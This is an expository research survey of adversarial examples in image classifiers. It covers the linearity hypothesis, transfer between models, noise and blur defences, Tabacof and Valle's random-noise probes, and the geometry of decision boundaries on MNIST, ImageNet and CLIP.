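With nine wrong labels available, random guessing would match the maxout network's wrong label 11% of the time. But some digits look alike, such as 4 and 9, and any two reasonable classifiers will tend to confuse the same ones. This may explain part of the RBF network's 54.3% agreement with the maxout network. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attribute the RBF network's agreement with the other models to a strong linear component in its own behaviour, since it also matched the softmax regression's wrong label 53.6% of the time. Either way, the evidence for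 a shared linear component is mainly the 30-point gap in how often the two shallow classifiers match the maxout network. The gap is large, although the two percentages come from different sets of images. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes.

They also trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. If adversarial images exploited the quirks of individual networks, averaging should have stopped most of them from working. Images designed to fool all twelve networks together fooled the average 91.1% of the time, and images designed to fool just one network still did so 87.9% of the time.

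Later work only partly supports the link between linearity and transfer. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that removing ReLUs from the later layers of the attacker's network produces images that fool other networks more often. But *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task on which adversarial images do not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so two models that learn the same task do not always share adversarial images. Agreement on the wrong label also looks weaker with more classes. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that a second network gives the wrong label the attacker chose far less often than it gives a wrong label of any kind. This is a harder test than the one on MNIST, where the attacker did not choose the label.

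### Classifiers that respond less linearly

If linearity is to blame, less linear classifiers should resist. The RBF network gives each class the probability

p(x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)),

where μ is the template and the matrix β makes the exponent more negative as the image moves away from it. Far from every template, all the probabilities are close to zero. A linear score does the opposite and grows without limit with distance from the boundary, which Goodfellow and colleagues also use to explain why networks give random noise images confident labels.

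The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST images perturbed by FGSM at ε = 0.25. Its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test images. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that their confidence is low when they are fooled. More than half the attacks still succeeded by the usual definition, which depends only on the label. The result therefore supports the linearity hypothesis more strongly as an explanation of confident mistakes than as an explanation of mistakes in general.

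RBF networks also generalise poorly, because they respond only to images close to a template. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions and other models with quadratic units, but every model that resisted the attack had a high error rate even on its training images. They suspect a trade-off between how easy a model is to train and how well it resists adversarial images.

A network with a hidden layer can also, in principle, resist adversarial changes by keeping its output constant around each training image while still separating the classes, which a linear model cannot do. When Goodfellow and colleagues included fresh FGSM images throughout training, a maxout network's error rate on such images fell to 17.9%. When they trained with random changes of ±ε to each pixel instead, the error rate was 86.2%. They attribute the difference to the fact that random changes have an expected dot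 product of zero with any weight vector and so rarely push an image towards the boundary.

Sotoudeh and Thakur found that training networks to resist attacks made them more linear, with up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines. The opposite result would have fit the linearity hypothesis. A linear score can still be hard to change if its slope is gentle.

### Separate predictions

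The hypothesis combines several claims, and evidence against one of them need not count against the others.

- **Shallow classifiers:** linear classifiers have adversarial images too, so depth is not the cause.
- **Dimension:** for the same change per pixel, a classifier becomes easier to fool as the number of pixels grows.
- **Near-linearity:** a deep network's scores change almost linearly over the length of an adversarial distortion, so one gradient step works nearly as well as a long search.
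- **Broad regions:** beyond the boundary, the wrong label persists along the attack direction and in many other directions.
- **Shared directions:** a change that fools a classifier on one image also fools it on many others.
- **Transfer:** the same images fool different classifiers trained for the same task, and usually receive the same wrong label.
- **Resistance:** classifiers that respond less linearly are harder to fool, or at least less confident when they are wrong.

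## Testing adversarial images with random noise on MNIST and ImageNet

Goodfellow and colleagues tracked the wrong label along a single line in pixel space. A noise probe tests many directions by repeatedly adding fresh random noise to an image. Two research groups ran such tests in 2014 and 2015, one hoping to find a defence and the other to learn about the adversarial regions.

### Noise and blur as a remedy

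Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, initially assumed that adversarial images lie in small, localised "blind-spots", and hoped that a little extra corruption would move the images out of them. They attacked four networks trained on MNIST: two with two hidden layers, a classifier built on an autoencoder, and a convolutional network. Their attack fooled each network on at least 99.6% of the digits, with average distortions of 0.084 to 0.098. Their printed formula for distortion lacks a square root, but these figures are in line with earlier ones if they measure distortion per pixel.

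Their first remedy was Gaussian noise. They ran each image through the network 20 times with fresh noise and averaged the predictions. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the convolutional network's input and all its hidden layers, it correctly classified more than 35% of the adversarial images but made a few more errors on ordinary digits. Well over half of the adversarial images still got a wrong label, even though the noise was about as large per pixel as the adversarial distortion.

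Their second remedy was Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The table shows the percentage of digits each network misclassified without blur and with blur over 5×5 and 11×11 pixel squares.

| Network | Ordinary digits: no blur | 5 × 5 | 11 × 11 | Adversarial digits: no blur | 5 × 5 | 11 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-unit network | 1.8 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 99.9 | 43.5 | 62.8 |
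| 200-unit network | 1.6 | 2.5 | 14.8 | 99.9 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| Autoencoder | 2.0 | 3.2 | 16.6 | 99.6 | 68.3 | 78.8 |
| Convolutional network | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 100 | 53.8 | 43.8 |

Blur did better than noise, but even the best result left more than 43% of the adversarial digits misclassified. The wider blur helped only the convolutional network. For the other three, it caused many errors on ordinary digits and also raised the error on adversarial ones.

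Gu and Rigazio inferred that the blind spots are "relatively large" in volume and locally continuous. The noise results support this better than the blur results. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it cancels changes that alternate from one pixel to the next rather than moving the image in a random direction. If much of the distortion alternates this way, as Gu and Rigazio conclude, blurring moves the image partway back to the original and could restore the label however large the region is.

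Two features of the experiment make the regions look more stable than they may be. First, Szegedy and colleagues had searched for a separate penalty constant for each image, but Gu and Rigazio saved time by using one constant for a whole network, set so that the attack succeeded on 99% of images. A constant that works for the hardest images pushes the easier ones further past the decision boundary than necessary, which makes it harder for noise to return them to the correct class. Gu and Rigazio's distortions were larger than the 0.06 or so that Szegedy and colleagues had needed for similar networks. Second, the error rate counts all wrong labels alike, so an image that noise moves from one wrong class to another still counts as an error.

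Corrections aimed in the right direction worked far better. Gu and Rigazio trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and placed it in front of the classifiers. Error rates on adversarial digits fell to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the autoencoder was trained on images that fooled a different network. Another autoencoder, trained only to remove Gaussian noise of 0.1, without adversarial images, reduced the error rates to between 4.9% and 11.5%. The adversarial digits were therefore close to images that the classifiers labeled correctly, and a network trained on digits could recover such images.

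The defence failed when Gu and Rigazio attacked the first autoencoder and a classifier as one network. Distortions of 0.038 to 0.051 were enough to fool the combined network, about half of what the classifiers alone had required.

### The smallest distortion as an optimisation problem

Tabacof and Valle designed their study to examine the regions directly. They posted it in 2015 and published it the following year, in the proceedings of a neural-network conference in Vancouver. They begin by defining the best possible adversarial image. Write x for the original, D for the distortion, y for the correct label and pᵢ for the probability that the classifier gives to class i for the image x + D. With L and U as the lowest and highest pixel values, the problem is:

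minimise ‖D‖ subject to L ≤ x + D ≤ U and max(p₁ − p_y, …, pₙ − p_y) > 0.

The second condition is met when any class is more probable than the correct one. Szegedy and colleagues had instead chosen the wrong label in advance.

Tabacof and Valle point out that this problem is not convex, even for a linear classifier. In a convex problem, the permitted points form a convex set. For logistic regression on MNIST, the images for which one particular wrong digit scores higher than the correct digit form a half-space. Any of the nine wrong digits counts, so the permitted set is the union of nine half-spaces, and the correct region lies between them.

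Finding the closest adversarial image can be a nonconvex problem, even for a classifier with a single input. Suppose the classifier labels numbers below 3 "low", numbers from 3 to 5 "medium" and numbers above 5 "high". If the original value is 4, then 2 and 6 both get wrong labels, but their midpoint is 4, which gets the correct one. A search that starts in one direction can settle on the nearest "low" value and miss a closer "high" one. For a linear classifier with only two classes, the wrongly labelled inputs form a single half-space, so the problem is convex.

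For a linear classifier the difficulty is also easy to get around, because the problem splits into one simple problem for each wrong class. Write zᵢ for the score of class i on the original image and wᵢ for its weights. Leaving the pixel limits aside, the shortest distortion that raises class i level with the correct class has length

(z_y − zᵢ) / ‖w_y − wᵢ‖₂

and points along wᵢ − w_y. Any slightly longer step in that direction puts class i ahead. One calculates this length for all nine wrong digits and takes the smallest.

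Suppose an image of a 4 scores 8 for "4", 6 for "9" and 5 for "7". The difference between the weights for 4 and 9 has length 1, and the difference between the weights for 4 and 7 has length 2. The image is 2/1 = 2 away from the boundary with "9" but only 3/2 = 1.5 away from the boundary with "7". The nearest wrong label is therefore "7", although "9" has the second-highest score. If the closest point on a boundary has pixel values outside the allowed range, the formula no longer applies, but finding the closest allowed point for each of the nine wrong labels is still a convex problem that a standard optimiser can solve.

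This shortcut does not work for a deep network. The boundary between the correct class and each wrong class may be curved or in several pieces, so even the optimization problem for a single wrong label can have many local solutions.

### Searching for the constant C

Like Szegedy and colleagues, Tabacof and Valle replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise ‖D‖ + C · H(p, pᴬ) subject to L ≤ x + D ≤ U.

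Here pᴬ is the target, a list of probabilities with 1 for a chosen wrong label and 0 for every other class. H is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which here equals the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the chosen label. In his master's dissertation, *Exploring Adversarial Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Tabacof (2017) writes the first term as the squared length. He also tried the sum of absolute pixel changes and found no improvement.

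The wrong label is again fixed. Tabacof and Valle picked it at random because trying all 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet photograph would have taken too long, and they treated the choice as one source of variation in their results. A random label is seldom the one nearest the image, so the distortions are usually larger than the smallest that would fool the classifier.

When the label is fixed, the penalised problem for logistic regression has no false minimum where the search could get stuck, because the region where the chosen digit scores highest is convex and the cross-entropy is a convex function of the pixels. The search could get stuck only on the two deep networks.

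The search for C starts with a very small value and doubles it until the attack works. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the lower and upper limits to approach the smallest value that succeeds. The lower limit starts at zero, because with C = 0 the distortion is zero and the attack always fails. The search stops when the two limits differ by less than a small preset amount, and it returns the last distortion that worked.

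Suppose the starting value and the gap are both 0.001, and the attack first succeeds at C = 1.024. The search needs ten doublings to reach that value and eleven halvings to close the gap, so the optimiser runs 21 times for one adversarial image. Each run may take up to 150 steps, though starting from the previous solution saves time. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, but the search adjusts C separately for each image, which Gu and Rigazio had not done, and tends to stop soon after the label changes.

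The optimiser was again box-constrained L-BFGS, here with a memory of 15 steps. It uses gradients computed by backpropagation. Tabacof notes that estimating a single gradient by changing each pixel value separately would take almost 200,000 runs of the network for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.

### The images and the probes

Tabacof and Valle applied this search to logistic regression and a convolutional network on MNIST, and to OverFeat on ImageNet. They trained the MNIST classifiers themselves and used OverFeat as released. The paper gives the convolutional network 64 and 128 filters in its two convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 256 units, while the dissertation gives 32 and 64 filters and 200 units. Both report the same error rate and the same distortion statistics, so one of the descriptions is probably a mistake.

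The experiments used 125 adversarial images for each classifier. For MNIST, these came from 125 correctly classified test digits drawn at random, each altered towards a random wrong label. For OverFeat, the ImageNet classifier, they came from five photographs in each of five classes (abaya, ambulance, banana, kit fox and volcano). Each photograph was altered five times, once each towards schooner, bolete (a mushroom), hook, lemur and safe. The 125 OverFeat images come from only 25 photographs, a narrow sample of a dataset with 1,000 classes.

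Tabacof and Valle added random noise to either an adversarial image or its original, gave the result to the classifier and recorded whether the label was the original one, the adversarial one or something else. They did this 100 times with fresh noise for each image at each noise level. For each classifier, this made 12,500 probes per level for the adversarial images and another 12,500 for the originals. They reasoned that a classifier will be consistent, even if consistently wrong, in a round, compact region and erratic in one that is sparse or broken up.

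They set the strength of the noise separately for each pair. With μ and σ² as the mean and variance of the distortion's pixel values, each pixel received an independent random amount from the Gaussian distribution

N(μ, λσ²),

where the noise level λ ran from 1/32 to 32. They then clamped the result, so that any pixel that had become darker than black or brighter than white went back to the limit.

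λ multiplies the variance, not the standard deviation. The paper and the dissertation give the same formula, and both describe the results in terms of variance. The instructions that Tabacof and Valle published with their code explain how to choose the type of noise but do not mention this scaling. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, noise at λ = 4 is twice as strong per pixel as the distortion, and the strongest noise, at λ = 32, is about 5.7 times as strong, not 32 times. The weakest is a little under a fifth as strong. At λ = 1, noise and distortion have about the same total length and differ mainly in direction.

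The absolute strength of the noise differed greatly between the datasets because OverFeat's distortions were so small, about two brightness levels per pixel. The strongest noise on its photographs was only about 11 levels out of 255, a light grain that leaves the picture recognisable. On MNIST, the strongest noise was about half the range from black to white.

The paper's table of distortion statistics gives a mean μ of 118.4 on the 0-to-255 scale for OverFeat. A distortion with that mean would brighten the whole photograph by almost half the range, yet the printed examples look the same as the originals. The figure probably includes a constant from the preparation of the images. Felix (2015), in the programming forum question *How to do normalization on pretrained imagenet models?*, quotes code for such networks that subtracts 118.380948 from every pixel value. Tabacof and Valle prepared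 their images by a similar subtraction, and they probably added the constant back when they converted the distortions to the 0-to-255 scale. If so, the true mean is close to zero.

They report that clamping had little effect on the noise in practice. That is plausible for photographs, but most of an MNIST image is black background, and on black pixels clamping removes the negative noise values, about half of the total. So the noise that reached the MNIST classifiers may have been up to about 30% weaker than λ indicates, and it would have brightened the background overall.

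### How long the wrong label lasted

For all three classifiers, Tabacof and Valle had to add noise considerably stronger than the original distortion before the adversarial label disappeared completely, and this was most pronounced for OverFeat. If the adversarial images were isolated points, or lay in pockets much smaller than the distortion, even the weakest noise would have removed the wrong label.

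The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones under the same noise. Tabacof and Valle single out the originals for logistic regression and OverFeat as remarkably robust, and conclude that adversarial regions, though not isolated, are less "well-behaved" than the regions around correctly classified images. Part of the difference comes from how they made the adversarial images. The search stops just after crossing the boundary, so an adversarial image starts close to the edge of its region, while its original is at least the full size of the distortion away from the part of the boundary that the search crossed.

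The averages hide wide variation. If half of all probes keep the adversarial label at some noise level, this could mean that every image keeps it half the time or that half of the images always keep it. Tabacof and Valle therefore also plotted each of the 125 experiments as its own curve. Some adversarial images lost their label at low noise levels. Others kept it at higher levels, and a few curves never fell at all, even at λ = 32. The outcome depended on the combination of photograph, original class and wrong label.

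On MNIST, weak noise restored the correct label for more of logistic regression's adversarial images than the convolutional network's. At high noise levels, though, more of logistic regression's images kept the wrong label.

Tabacof and Valle write in their abstract that adversarial images "appear in large regions in the pixel space". In their discussion, they conclude more carefully that adversarial images are "not necessarily isolated, spurious points" and that many of them lie in relatively dense regions. The second claim fits the individual curves better, because some curves fall early, and those images may lie in thin or small regions. It is harder to say how wide the regions around the other images are, because random noise is an inefficient way to reach a boundary.

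### Noise with heavier tails

Adversarial distortions differ from Gaussian noise in the distribution of their pixel changes as well as in direction. Most pixels change very little and a few change a great deal, so extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution with the same variance. The excess kurtosis of the distortions, which measures this and is zero for a Gaussian, averaged 7.8 for logistic regression, 17.6 for the convolutional network and 6.5 for OverFeat.

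To find out whether these extreme values matter, Tabacof and Valle made a second kind of noise by drawing each pixel's value at random, with repeats allowed, from the distortion's own pixel values. This noise has the distortion's mix of small and large changes, but in random positions. It also has the same variance as the distortion, so they could compare it with Gaussian noise only at λ = 1.

On ImageNet, the heavy-tailed noise changed more labels than Gaussian noise of the same strength, for both adversarial and original images, but the two had similar effects on MNIST.

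If OverFeat's scores were linear, its different responses to the two kinds of noise would be surprising. Noise changes a linear score by the sum of many small contributions, one from each pixel value. Unless a few pixels have most of the weight, this sum nearly follows a bell curve, so only the variance of the noise should matter, not the shape of its distribution. The similar effects of the two noises on logistic regression, whose scores are linear, are therefore expected. OverFeat's different responses suggest that its scores are noticeably nonlinear even within the range of this weak noise. But the convolutional network is also nonlinear, and the two kinds of noise had nearly the same effect on it. Tabacof and Valle also describe the variances only as "essentially the same", and a slight difference in strength could account for some of the gap.

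For almost every image tested with OverFeat, either all 100 probes kept the starting label or all of them changed it. On MNIST, the proportion of probes that kept the label varied smoothly from one image to the next.

In some cases all 100 probes changed the label, which a single flat boundary could not produce. Zero-mean noise is as likely to push an image away from such a boundary as towards it, so at least half of the probes should keep the original label. In these cases, the boundary must curve around the image, or several boundaries must meet close to it. Some of OverFeat's regions are therefore narrow in many directions at the scale of the noise, though others withstood much stronger noise.

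Both kinds of noise are generated independently for each pixel, so neither reproduces a distortion's spatial pattern. On MNIST, Tabacof and Valle could faintly see the distortions erasing parts of the original digit and adding parts of another. They consider the role of such spatial patterns the next important question.

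## What surviving noise shows about the size of a region

Many of Tabacof and Valle's adversarial images kept their wrong labels under random noise at least as large as the adversarial distortion. This is only weak evidence that the region of wrong labels is about as wide as the distortion, because in hundreds of dimensions random noise hardly moves an image in any particular direction. Even if an adversarial image lies just past a flat boundary, most of its noisy copies can stay on the wrong side. In two or three dimensions, the same result would mean that the region is about that wide.

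### Noise next to a flat boundary

Tabacof and Valle did not compare their results with what a flat boundary would produce, but the calculation is short. It assumes that the region of wrong labels is a half-space and that a distortion of length L crosses its boundary at right angles. The adversarial image lies slightly past the boundary, by a distance fL called the overshoot. If f = 0.01, for example, the last 1% of the distortion lies beyond the boundary.

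Now add Gaussian noise with a total length of about L. The noise spreads this length evenly over n perpendicular directions, where n is the number of pixel values, so its standard deviation along any one of them is L/√n. Only movement at right angles to the boundary can bring the image back, and the other n − 1 directions run parallel to it. A noisy copy returns to the correct side if the noise pushes it back by more than fL, which is f√n standard deviations. The probability is

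P(return) = Φ(−f√n),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The table gives this probability for several overshoots.

| Overshoot | MNIST (n = 784) | CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072) | OverFeat (n = 146,523) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 48% | 35% |
| 1% | 39% | 29% | 0.006% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.3% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 0.3% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At an overshoot of 1%, about 39% of noisy copies return to the correct side of the boundary on MNIST. For OverFeat, only about 0.006% do, or roughly one of the 12,500 probes that Tabacof and Valle ran at each noise level.

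The noise level λ multiplies the variance, so f√n becomes f√(n/λ) when λ is not 1. At the strongest level, λ = 32, an overshoot of 1% gives a return rate of 48% on MNIST and 25% for OverFeat.

The original image lies on the other side of the boundary at a distance of (1 − f)L, which is 99 times the overshoot when f is 1%. Noise at λ = 32 would push the original across the boundary about once in two million probes on MNIST, and practically never for OverFeat.

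If the region is a plain half-space, then wrong labels should therefore survive noise as large as the adversarial distortion, the original images should be much more stable, and adversarial images should be more robust to noise on ImageNet than on MNIST. Tabacof and Valle found all three. The difference between the datasets could come from the number of pixels alone, if the search overshot the boundary by similar relative amounts on both.

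### Pockets and slabs

If wrong labels survive noise of length L, the images can't lie in tiny pockets, because the noise would almost always move an image out of a ball of radius L/2, even from the centre. To keep its wrong label, an image must be able to move by about L in most random directions without leaving the region.

An image can keep its label under noise without having that much room in every direction. Suppose an OverFeat image lies in the middle of a flat slab of wrong labels that is only 2% as thick as the distortion is long. Noise as long as the distortion would have to move the image 3.8 standard deviations towards either face to change its label, so the image would keep its label in 99.99% of probes. If the region were equally thin in a hundred perpendicular directions, the image would still keep its label in almost 99% of probes. A noise probe can therefore show that a region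 extends far in most directions, but not that it is compact or thick in every direction.

### Curved boundaries and other classes

A flat boundary cannot explain the results under strong noise. However strong the noise, at most half of the noisy copies would cross back over a flat boundary, yet all but a few of Tabacof and Valle's adversarial images lost their wrong label once the noise was strong enough.

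A slight curve in the boundary is enough to produce this. Suppose the region of wrong labels is a huge ball of radius R, with the adversarial image just inside its surface. At a sideways distance of ℓ, the surface has curved away from its tangent plane by about ℓ²/(2R). Noise of length ℓ moves the image almost entirely sideways, so it brings the image closer to the surface by about that amount.

If an OverFeat image has an overshoot of 1% and the region is a ball whose radius is 360 times the length of the distortion, noise at λ = 1 moves the image outward by 0.14% of the distortion's length, and only about 0.05% of the noisy copies leave the ball. At λ = 32 the noise is 5.7 times as long. The outward movement grows with the square of the noise's length, to 4.4%, which is more than four times the overshoot. About 99% of the copies then leave the ball, so almost all of them lose the wrong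 label even though the region is hundreds of times wider than the distortion.

Real decision boundaries may curve one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. These effects partly cancel under random noise, so the average curvature over all directions determines how many noisy copies of an adversarial image leave the region.

Noise can also raise the score of a third class above both the original and the adversarial one, and with 1,000 classes there are many candidates. But for OverFeat, even the strongest noise typically moves an image by only 1.5% of the distortion's length along any one direction, so a third class can become the label only if its boundary passes about that close to the adversarial image. On MNIST the figure is 20%, so a third digit is more likely to become the label.

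### Random and worst-case distances

Several researchers have measured how flat the boundaries of deep networks are, starting from ordinary images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed that a classifier's resistance to random noise can differ greatly from its resistance to adversarial changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, related the two kinds of resistance for classifiers with curved boundaries.

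The worst-case distance r from an image is the length of the shortest change that alters its label. The random distance is how far one must move from the image along a randomly chosen line before the label changes. If the boundary is flat and the space has d dimensions, the random distance is about √d times r, or roughly 400r for the ImageNet networks tested.

This relation also holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. To define curvature, Fawzi and colleagues take each point on the boundary between two classes and fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays inside one class's region. They do this on both sides and define the curvature as 1/R, where R is the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary.

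For a single random direction, their proof requires R to be at least 5d times r, which is more than 700,000 times r for an ImageNet network. The requirement is strict because the random distance is so long. Over a sideways distance of √d·r, a boundary of radius R curves by about d·r²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than d·r/2.

Their experiments support flatness over shorter distances. In two-dimensional slices of pixel space around randomly chosen test images, the boundaries were nearly flat except where two of them met. The curvature they estimated from one set of slices was low enough for the theorem to apply to attacks confined to a random subspace with a thousandth of the dimensions of pixel space, but they did not show this for a single direction. For attacks confined to larger random subspaces, the measured distances matched the predictions to within 10%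 on average. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) found a similar match for success rates.

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse noise and correlated Gaussian noise. They report that the resulting bounds also accurately predict the behaviour of deep networks.

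The boundary in the OverFeat example is curved, but it can still be nearly flat on this scale. Over the length of Tabacof and Valle's strongest noise, it curves by 4.4% of the distortion's length. This hardly changes the original image's distance to the boundary. But it is larger than an overshoot of 1%, so for an adversarial image with that overshoot, the curvature decides which label most noisy copies get.

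### From errors in noise to the nearest adversarial image

The flat-boundary formula also works in reverse. If a known share of noisy copies of an ordinary image get a wrong label, the formula gives the distance to the boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to ask whether adversarial images are any closer than a network's errors in noise would suggest. With noise of standard deviation σ per pixel value and an error rate of μ, the distance is

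−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so noise of 0.1 implies a boundary 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, noise of that strength has a total length of about 5.5. The nearest wrong label is thus 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy, and nothing about the boundary needs to be unusual.

Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise strength that gave an error rate of 1%, then searched for the nearest misclassified image with projected gradient descent. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts, both for networks trained in the ordinary way and for networks trained on noisy images. A network trained on adversarial images departed from that line the most, with boundaries farther away than predicted.

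The match is looser for single images. In one CIFAR-10 example, noise of 0.04 turned 0.21% of copies into "frog", and the attack reached that label at a distance of 0.159. The paper reports a predicted distance of 0.081, but its formula gives about 0.115 for these figures. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise of 0.08 produced "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. The formula predicts a distance of about 0.25, and the attack reached that label at 0.19. When any wrong label counted as a success, the attack reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so the distance to each wrong class has to be compared with the rate at which noise produces that class.

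One of the slices from Ford and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the shape of a region. They took a CIFAR-10 image that the network misclassified in about 1.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05. They then averaged many of these misclassified copies, each about 2.8 away from the original. The average was only 0.33 away and was still misclassified. A half-space would produce this result, because averaging cancels the copies' sideways movements and leaves the small push across the boundary that they have in common. If the copies had landed in separate pockets, there would be no reason to expect their average to land in one too.

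Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for errors of any shape. It limits the distance to the nearest error from the noisy copies, rather than from the clean image. If the share μ of copies that are errors is below one half, at least half of all copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The median distance equals this limit when the errors fill a half-space, and it is no larger for any other shape with the same error rate. If the errors were scattered over many small pockets, they would typically be much closer.

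In five networks, the measured distances were close to the limit. This suggests that the errors form something like a half-space at the scale of the noise. But the attack can miss very small pockets of errors, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

Errors on noisy images are also hard to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of 0.15. It classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Another network, trained and tested with noise of 0.1, misclassified at least 0.1% of the noisy copies of each image in about 40% of the test set. By the flat-boundary formula, each of those images has a misclassified point within a distance of about 0.31.

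MNIST was an exception, because a network trained to resist small adversarial changes was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3). The resistant network appears to convert each pixel to black or white at a threshold. Small changes to a pixel then have no effect, but noise pushes many pixels across the threshold at once. The network's decision boundary is far from flat, so its errors in noise are a poor guide to the distance to the nearest adversarial image.

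### What surrounds an adversarial image

Ford et al. and Fawzi et al. mostly explored the space around ordinary images. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) also explored the space around adversarial images. From each image, they moved step by step in many random directions (1,568 on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10) until the label changed, and recorded the distance and the new label.

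Warren He and colleagues compared three attacks. The first, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest distortion that changes the label, so its images land only just past the decision boundary. The second is the fast gradient sign method. Warren He's team designed the third to leave a safety margin. It minimises the distortion but requires a wrong label both at the adversarial image and at 19 points around it, in perpendicular directions.

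Around the adversarial images with the smallest distortion, a short step in nearly every direction led back to the original class. If the boundary were flat, at most half of the directions would lead back. Because the steps returned to the original class alone, the result suggests a curved boundary rather than interference from a third class. Ordinary images were generally farther from the boundary and, especially on MNIST, had a greater variety of neighbouring classes.

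The same effect appears in a defence that He and colleagues tested, which adds uniform noise to each of 100 copies of an image and takes the most common label. The table shows the percentage of images that ordinarily trained networks labelled correctly by this vote.

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99 | 93 | 66 |
| Smallest distortion | 95 | 71 | 64 |
| Distortion with a margin | 1 | 5 | 16 |
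| Fast gradient sign method | 16 | 16 | 22 |

If the boundary were flat, the vote would be a coin toss at best, because at least half of the noisy copies would be expected to keep the wrong label. On MNIST, the vote restored the correct label for 95% of the smallest-distortion images, which suggests a curved boundary, but the curve may be very gentle. The noise was about 2.4 times as long as the average distortion. If the distortion overshot the boundary by 1%, the adversarial region could be a ball with a radius of up to 280 distortion lengths and most copies would still land outside it. An adversarial image can therefore have the correct class on almost every side and still belong to a region far larger than the distortion.

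The images with a margin had an average distortion about twice the smallest on MNIST and ImageNet, and only 37% larger on CIFAR-10, yet the vote hardly ever restored their labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Regions that withstand noise therefore lie only a little beyond the points where the smallest-distortion attack stops. The result of testing an adversarial image with noise depends on where the attack stopped as well as on the region.

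The surroundings of these sturdier images still differed from those of ordinary images. A small network that He and colleagues trained on the neighbouring classes and the distances to the boundary told the two kinds of image apart with 90.4% accuracy on MNIST.

### Weak and strong noise on CLIP

Recent experiments have repeated the noise probe on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) measured how far noise moves an image within the model's internal representation. Under weak noise, adversarial images moved less than ordinary ones, an effect Xing and colleagues call "false stability". Under strong noise, they moved disproportionately far. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports much larger shifts for adversarial images than for ordinary ones as the noise increases from 4 to 32 brightness levels.

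Xing and colleagues' attack keeps raising the model's loss after the image crosses the boundary, within a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, so the image can end up well past the boundary. One would expect such images to resist weak noise, whatever the shape of the region beyond.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, measured the effect on labels, using the same kind of attack with a limit of 4 brightness levels per pixel. Across eight image collections, the attack reduced CLIP's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.01%. Uniform noise of up to 4 levels restored almost none of the lost accuracy. Noise of up to 48 levels raised accuracy on adversarial images to 60.5%, compared with about 65% on ordinary images under the same noise.

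More than half of the adversarial images thus returned to their correct labels, which a flat boundary cannot explain. Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial images lie in fragile "isolated local basins" of the model's representation. But a large curved region in pixel space would also produce this result. The strong noise was about seven times as long as the distortion. Even if nearly the whole distortion lay beyond the boundary, this noise would move most copies out of a ball whose radius was 24 times the length of the distortion. Noise of up to 4 levels would reduce the distance past the boundary by less than 1%, so the label would stay wrong.

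In two versions of CLIP trained on adversarial images, noise shifted adversarial and ordinary images by similar amounts, and strong noise did not clearly improve accuracy on adversarial images. Malik and colleagues interpret this as a sign that adversarial training removes the basins. Flatter boundaries would also explain why the noise no longer restored correct labels.

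## Shallow against deep classifiers on the same task

Tabacof and Valle attacked two classifiers trained on MNIST, logistic regression and a convolutional network, with the same search, then probed both with noise. If depth causes adversarial images, logistic regression should be harder to fool than the deep network because it has no hidden layers. Under the linearity hypothesis, it should be no harder to fool, and perhaps easier.

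### Two conclusions from one experiment

In the noise probes, neither classifier's adversarial images were consistently better at keeping their wrong labels. Logistic regression's images lost them more often than the deep classifier's under weak noise, but less often under strong noise.

Tabacof and Valle write in their abstract that the shallow classifier "seems more robust" than the deep one. In their closing discussion, they claim only that logistic regression "seems no more susceptible", which would also be true if the two were equally robust. They don't say in either place which measurement they are relying on, and Tabacof kept both wordings in his 2017 dissertation. The weak-noise result fits the claim in the abstract, but the strong-noise result counts against it.

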